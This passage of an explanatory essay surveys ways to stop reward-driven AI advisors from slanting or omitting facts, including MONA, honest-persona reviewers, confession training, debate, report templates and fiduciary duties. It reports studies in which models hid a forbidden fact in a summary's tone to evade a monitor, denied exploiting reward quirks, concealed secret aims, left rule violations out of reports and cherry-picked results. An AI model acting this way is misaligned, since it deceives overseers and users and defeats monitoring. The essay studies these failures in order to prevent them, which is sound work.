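An assistant rewarded for sales gets the highest reward by giving the glowing description of sofa A. With a reward based on the last column, it does better with sofa B, because more people want sofa B when they know the plain facts. It also has no reason to prefer either wording.

The method is less useful for an advisor that only writes reports. The launch advisor can affect the launch only through what the board believes, so if the developer removes that path, every report earns the same reward. The advisor then has no reason to slant its report, but also no reason to make it informative, so the developer has to supply one, such as a reward for accuracy.

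Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated service that recommended articles and earned reward from clicks. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Three versions of the method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and each added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. A system can influence people without being rewarded for it, so the method is safe only if the unrewarded behaviour is harmless. For example, a model that had learned one-sided writing from advertisements could keep writing that way without any reward for it.

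The estimates are also hard to make. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't separate an action's effect through the delicate thing from its other effects. The developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions, and a poor guess about what customers would do after a neutral description would introduce errors into the reward.

### Approval before the outcome is known

Another way to cut the link is to reward each action only for what an overseer expects of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

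r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with a single term:

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. An advisor trained this way would earn reward for a report that an informed overseer considered useful, whether or not the board then launched the project.

In one experiment, a reward tied to outcomes taught a model to frame facts. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

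With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were better than they could have been without the forbidden fact, the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, a Welsh woman and an English woman each earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that the English applicant had very little disposable income left. With MONA, the reward for the summary did not depend on the later decision, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the result.

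The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model decide each loan from the summary. They approved summaries that led to the right decision, and the slanted tone came back. The fixed copy was in the same position as a board reading an advisor's report, so this approval was in effect an outcome-linked reward. A developer could make the same mistake by training its raters on examples of reports that had led to launches. Asking a prediction market how useful a summary will be carries a similar risk, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict that the summary would succeed.

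MONA doesn't prevent misbehavior that earns a reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, and another is a one-page report that leaves out a fact without the overseer noticing. The method also prevents a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

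Unlike approval in advance, hindsight feedback penalises harmful omissions that no overseer noticed, but it makes the reward depend on the outcome again. That seems worthwhile if the developer can measure what the decision-maker values. If the only measurable outcome is a sale, approval in advance is better, because the overseer may notice some omissions, whereas rewarding sales would encourage them.

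### A reporter with no stake

A company may be unwilling to stop rewarding its AI advisor for sales. It could keep that reward for the model that sells and have another model write the report, but the second model may lack information that the first one has.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to make a reviewer that is both independent and well informed. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that stays off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reviewer can't change how the main model behaves. The adapter then switches on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer with access to the model's internal activity.

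They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. The model never admitted the behaviour by itself. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary copy of Llama, which had never learned about the quirks, flagged only 46.1% of the exploiting answers. These results come from the best of several review prompts, and the researchers trained each version only once. If 100 of every 1,000 answers exploited a quirk, the persona would flag about 97 of them and 42 of the other 900, so about three in ten flags would be false alarms.

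A conflict of interest can bias such a reporter even though nobody rewards it for sales. The reporter shares most of its weights with the main model, so if training on launches has raised that model's estimate of a project's chance of success from 50% to 70%, an honest reporter that draws on the estimate will report 70%. Training data could also bias the reporter if the developer used the old advisor's reports to teach it to write, and so could approval ratings if the managers who rate its reports earn bonuses for launches.

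A model with separate weights, trained only for accuracy and rated by people with no stake in the outcomes, would avoid all three problems. It would have to read the company's files itself, which would roughly double the amount of reading. That is reasonable for reports about a project, because the important facts are in the files. The separate model would work less well for reports about what the first model did or intended, unless complete logs exist.

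### Paying the advisor to confess

A developer can also leave the conflict in place and reward the advisor for admitting what it did. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to add a "confession" after the main answer. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's score. According to Dietz and colleagues, the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

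This separation is harder to maintain for an advisor whose reward comes from a decision. Suppose the advisor gets a reward of 1 for a launch, and leaving out a bad result raises the chance of a launch from 0.3 to 0.7. If only an auditor reads the confession, the advisor can collect both the launch reward and the reward for honesty. If the board reads the confession before it decides, the chance of a launch falls back to 0.3, so honesty lowers the advisor's expected launch reward by 0.4. The expected penalty for a false confession then has to exceed 0.4. If a grader caught a quarter of false confessions, about the rate at which one of Fox and colleagues' checkers caught omissions, the penalty would have to be above 1.6, because 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. Confessions are therefore easiest to train when the decision-maker, who most needs them, doesn't see them before deciding.

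Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it more likely to admit hidden aims. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They later gave the model aims and told it not to disclose them. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although other flights were much cheaper. When asked, the trained model nearly always admitted having a secret aim, whereas the original model always denied it. The trained model falsely confessed at most 1% of the time.

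The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the secret aim, however, so the visitors would still have had the expensive flights. Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about secret aims, partly because overpaying for a flight isn't obviously harmful. Many selective reports aren't obviously harmful either. The model could also read its secret aim in its instructions, whereas an advisor that learned to favour launches through thousands of rewarded reports may have no aim it can describe.

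### Do admissions cover omissions?

It is less clear that a self-report would reveal a missing fact. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs. In each log, an agent had sent a broad query that never returned, and then had to answer a question that only this query's results could answer. With no further request, 73 answers used older, narrower data and didn't mention the problem. Adding "Be honest in your response" reduced that number to nine, but most of the answers that mentioned the missing results still gave the figure from the older data.

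Rocchia also asked the model to attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 of the 100 cases, the answer didn't mention the missing data, and neither did the record. When the answer did disclose missing data, the record repeated the disclosure. The model could identify the missing data when asked directly, since in an earlier check it had correctly said yes for all 110 logs when asked whether any query had left data missing. The study only prompted the model for a record, though, and a model rewarded for complete records might do better.

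Other agents also fail to report things they have evidently noticed. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule in a company document. When told to keep going until the work was done, the models broke the rule in 43.6% of runs, nearly always after it had appeared on their screen. Their final reports often didn't disclose the violation. A general request for honesty may not be enough when the truth conflicts with the agent's goal, as *Trilemma* (2026) found for agents that negotiated tasks on behalf of employees who had reasons they wanted to keep confidential.

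The best sign that training can reduce omission comes from models that developers had trained to avoid certain subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese models 90 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts, noting which ones each answer stated, left out or contradicted. Further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, but no method removed every falsehood. When asked to judge their own answers, the models identified false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did, so these models, too, had information that their answers left out.

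Rewarding a model for confessing can also lead it to make false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model confessed to four habits it had never been trained to have, including self-promotion, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a harmless control model that gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose content depended largely on the question. Auditors should therefore check a confession against the logs.

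### Advisors with opposite interests

A board can also learn the missing fact from a second advisor with the opposite incentive. Suppose one advisor earns reward if the company launches the booking system and another earns it if the company doesn't. Both know the results from the two branches, and neither can fake a figure. The first reports the 12% rise in bookings, and the second reports the 8% of bookings that the system lost. The board learns both facts even if it never asks why an advisor is silent. Milgrom and Roberts analysed this kind of competition between interested parties in 1986. Competition requires much less of the board than the unravelling argument, which works only if the board is sceptical.

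Having two opposed advisors also makes limited space less of a problem. When one advisor picked ten favourable results out of 1,000, the board couldn't tell a system with 300 good results from one with 700. With two advisors, it would see ten good results and ten bad ones in either case, but one advisor would always gain by stating the total number of good results. The advisor that wants a launch would state it if it were 700, and its rival would if it were 300.

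Competition between advisors prevents selective reporting only if someone who knows the omitted fact gains by revealing it. Assistants from two furniture shops will point out the faults in each other's sofas, but both are biased towards a sale because neither earns anything by telling the customer that the old sofa is good enough.

Rivals can also overlook the same facts. Suppose a critic has a 40% chance of missing any given adverse fact. Adding a second critic that searches independently would cut the chance that both miss it to 16%, but adding a copy of the same model that overlooks the same facts would leave it at 40%.

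When the board can't check what advisors say, adding an advisor can make another less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows this with a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose the best share of branches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The board and each advisor privately run one trial, whose chance of passing equals that share. After n trials with k passes, the board's best estimate of the share is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

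With one advisor there are two trials, so reporting a pass instead of a fail raises the estimate by 1/4. An advisor that wants the estimate to be b higher gains from this lie only if b is above 1/8. If b is smaller, the lie puts the estimate further above the advisor's target than the truth would leave it below. With a second advisor who reports honestly, there are three trials, so the same lie raises the estimate by only 1/5, and the first advisor gains from it if b is above 1/10. An advisor with b = 0.11 would therefore report honestly if it were the only advisor, but lie if the second were added. If the second advisor's information is also poorer, the board may do better to consult only the first.

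Competition can also determine what advisors look for. In Dewatripont and Tirole's 1999 model, which Migrow and colleagues cite, advocates can conceal evidence against their cause but can't forge it. AI advocates fit this model more closely if the board, or a program, can trace every figure they cite to a file.

### Tests of AI debate

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as whether particular safety concerns exist about mirror life. They selected judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single model that argued for one answer, right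 or wrong, left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after.

People who read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing between the two possible answers. Weighted voting by groups of judges was more accurate, at 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

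A single advocate may distort people's confidence more than it harms their accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who held mainstream views and stayed wrong about a claim, confidence rose by 20.0% after hearing one advocate and by 9.9% after a debate.

Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments suggesting that debate helps most when the debaters can read a source that the judge can't. This is encouraging because a board usually can't read everything its advisor can. However, these experiments measure whether judges choose the right answer, not how often a debater brings up a fact that the other side left out.

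Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. If the judge gave a solution a score of r, a critic that argued against the solution received a reward of 1 − r. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

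The same model played both solver and critic, so opposite rewards can be useful even when the two roles share weights. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left too little room to explain a fault properly.

A critic can't find an omitted test result by reading an advisor's report, as it could find a mistake in a proof, so it would need the same files as the advisor and the time to read them. The critic would also have its own bias, since it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the report. A developer could offset this by rewarding the critic for confirming good reports as well as for exposing bad ones.

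### Fixing the contents of the report in advance

If someone other than the advisor decides what a report must contain, the advisor has fewer chances to select information in its own favour. A template might require the number of bookings lost at each branch, the worst test result and a list of the files the advisor didn't open.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of 12 papers that introduced tests for AI agents, suggests that people tend to report what a form requires. None of the papers misstated the items the audit looked for. Every zero score was for an item that the paper left out and the template did not require. The audit recommends that the software that runs the tests record these details automatically. It covered only 12 papers and did not compare templates, so it is weak evidence that better forms would help.

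Rocchia's model recognised missing data when asked directly but usually declared that nothing was unresolved, so the question "How many queries returned no result?" is likely to work better on the form than "Is anything unresolved?" A program that fills in the number from the logs would work better still. However, a long form makes every report longer, and an advisor can hide one alarming figure among fifty harmless ones that it had to include.

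A template doesn't stop an advisor from running many tests and reporting the luckiest result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study by Owen in which research agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Once Owen removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

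Registration addresses selective reporting by making the advisor say what it will test and what will count as success before it sees any results. In the earlier example of 20 tests of a useless change, reporting the best one gives a 64% chance of a false success. If the advisor has to name one test in advance, the chance is 5%. If it registers all 20 and counts only results that luck would produce at most 0.25% of the time, the chance is again about 5%.

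The stricter standard also misses some real improvements. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% standard has only about a 37% chance at the 0.25% standard. A company that worries more about missing a good idea than about launching a bad one might prefer to see all 20 results with no pass mark.

An AI agent can run a test in minutes, see that it succeeded and then register it. This is harder to do with a drug trial, because enrolling patients is slow and visible. A system the agent doesn't control therefore needs to record each of the agent's runs as it starts.

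In Rocchia's study, a registered plan kept the author from claiming a result. He had an interest in the result because he had written the software that the record's format came from. He published his plan before the main runs, and a program checked before each later stage that the plan hadn't changed. The plan barred any claim if a human check agreed with the AI judge less than 80% of the time in any category. In the category that decided the comparison of the written answers, the two agreed on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%, so he made no claim about whether the record changed the answers. An advisor could still register an easy test, so the board should choose the test or have somebody independent choose it.

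### What the developer owes the user

All of these measures depend on the developer, which may profit from the bias. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people rely on over time owe their users duties like a trustee's. The central duty is loyalty, which forbids the developer to put its own interests ahead of the user's. A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she profits from breaches this duty even if the investment does well. By the same reasoning, a developer with a conflict of interest would be at fault even if no one could show that a report had misled a user, which matters because omissions are hard to prove.

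Under this doctrine, a developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict's effect on its judgement, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. For the launch advisor, eliminating the conflict would mean dropping the reward for launches. Neutralising it might mean having an independent model write the reports.

Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, with independent reviews and records of why the developer made each choice. US rules for stock analysts similarly keep investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Lange thinks separation is harder for AI, because a financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, while a commercial assistant may be trained directly to increase engagement. Separating the teams achieves little if engagement figures still go into the reward.

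The proposal concerns what developers owe people, not what the law requires. It covers lasting relationships, so a single conversation about a sofa may fall outside it. Critics of earlier, broader plans to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that such duties would be hard to enforce at scale and might displace stronger regulation. Lange replies that this narrower proposal is meant to complement regulation.

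Companies have also made their own commitments about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles the companies' published positions as of May 2026.

| Service | Published position, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for some users of the Free and Go plans; OpenAI states that ads don't influence answers |
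| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, matched to the whole conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some markets within the overview |
| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its platforms; it discloses no paid placement in replies |
| Perplexity | Shows products for sale; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

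Putting advertisements outside the answer lets readers see which words a sponsor paid for, but not whether the answer itself is neutral. Qiu and Mei point out that a commercial interest can affect which sources an assistant uses, which options it compares and how it describes them, even when no sponsored product appears. Readers can't allow for a comparison the assistant never made in the way they can discount a labelled advertisement.

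These commitments also concern what users see, while a reward tied to outcomes shapes the model during training. A service could keep every advertisement in a labelled box and still train its model on whether users came back or bought something. To rule this out, a company would have to disclose which outcomes affect the reward and let an outsider check the training records.
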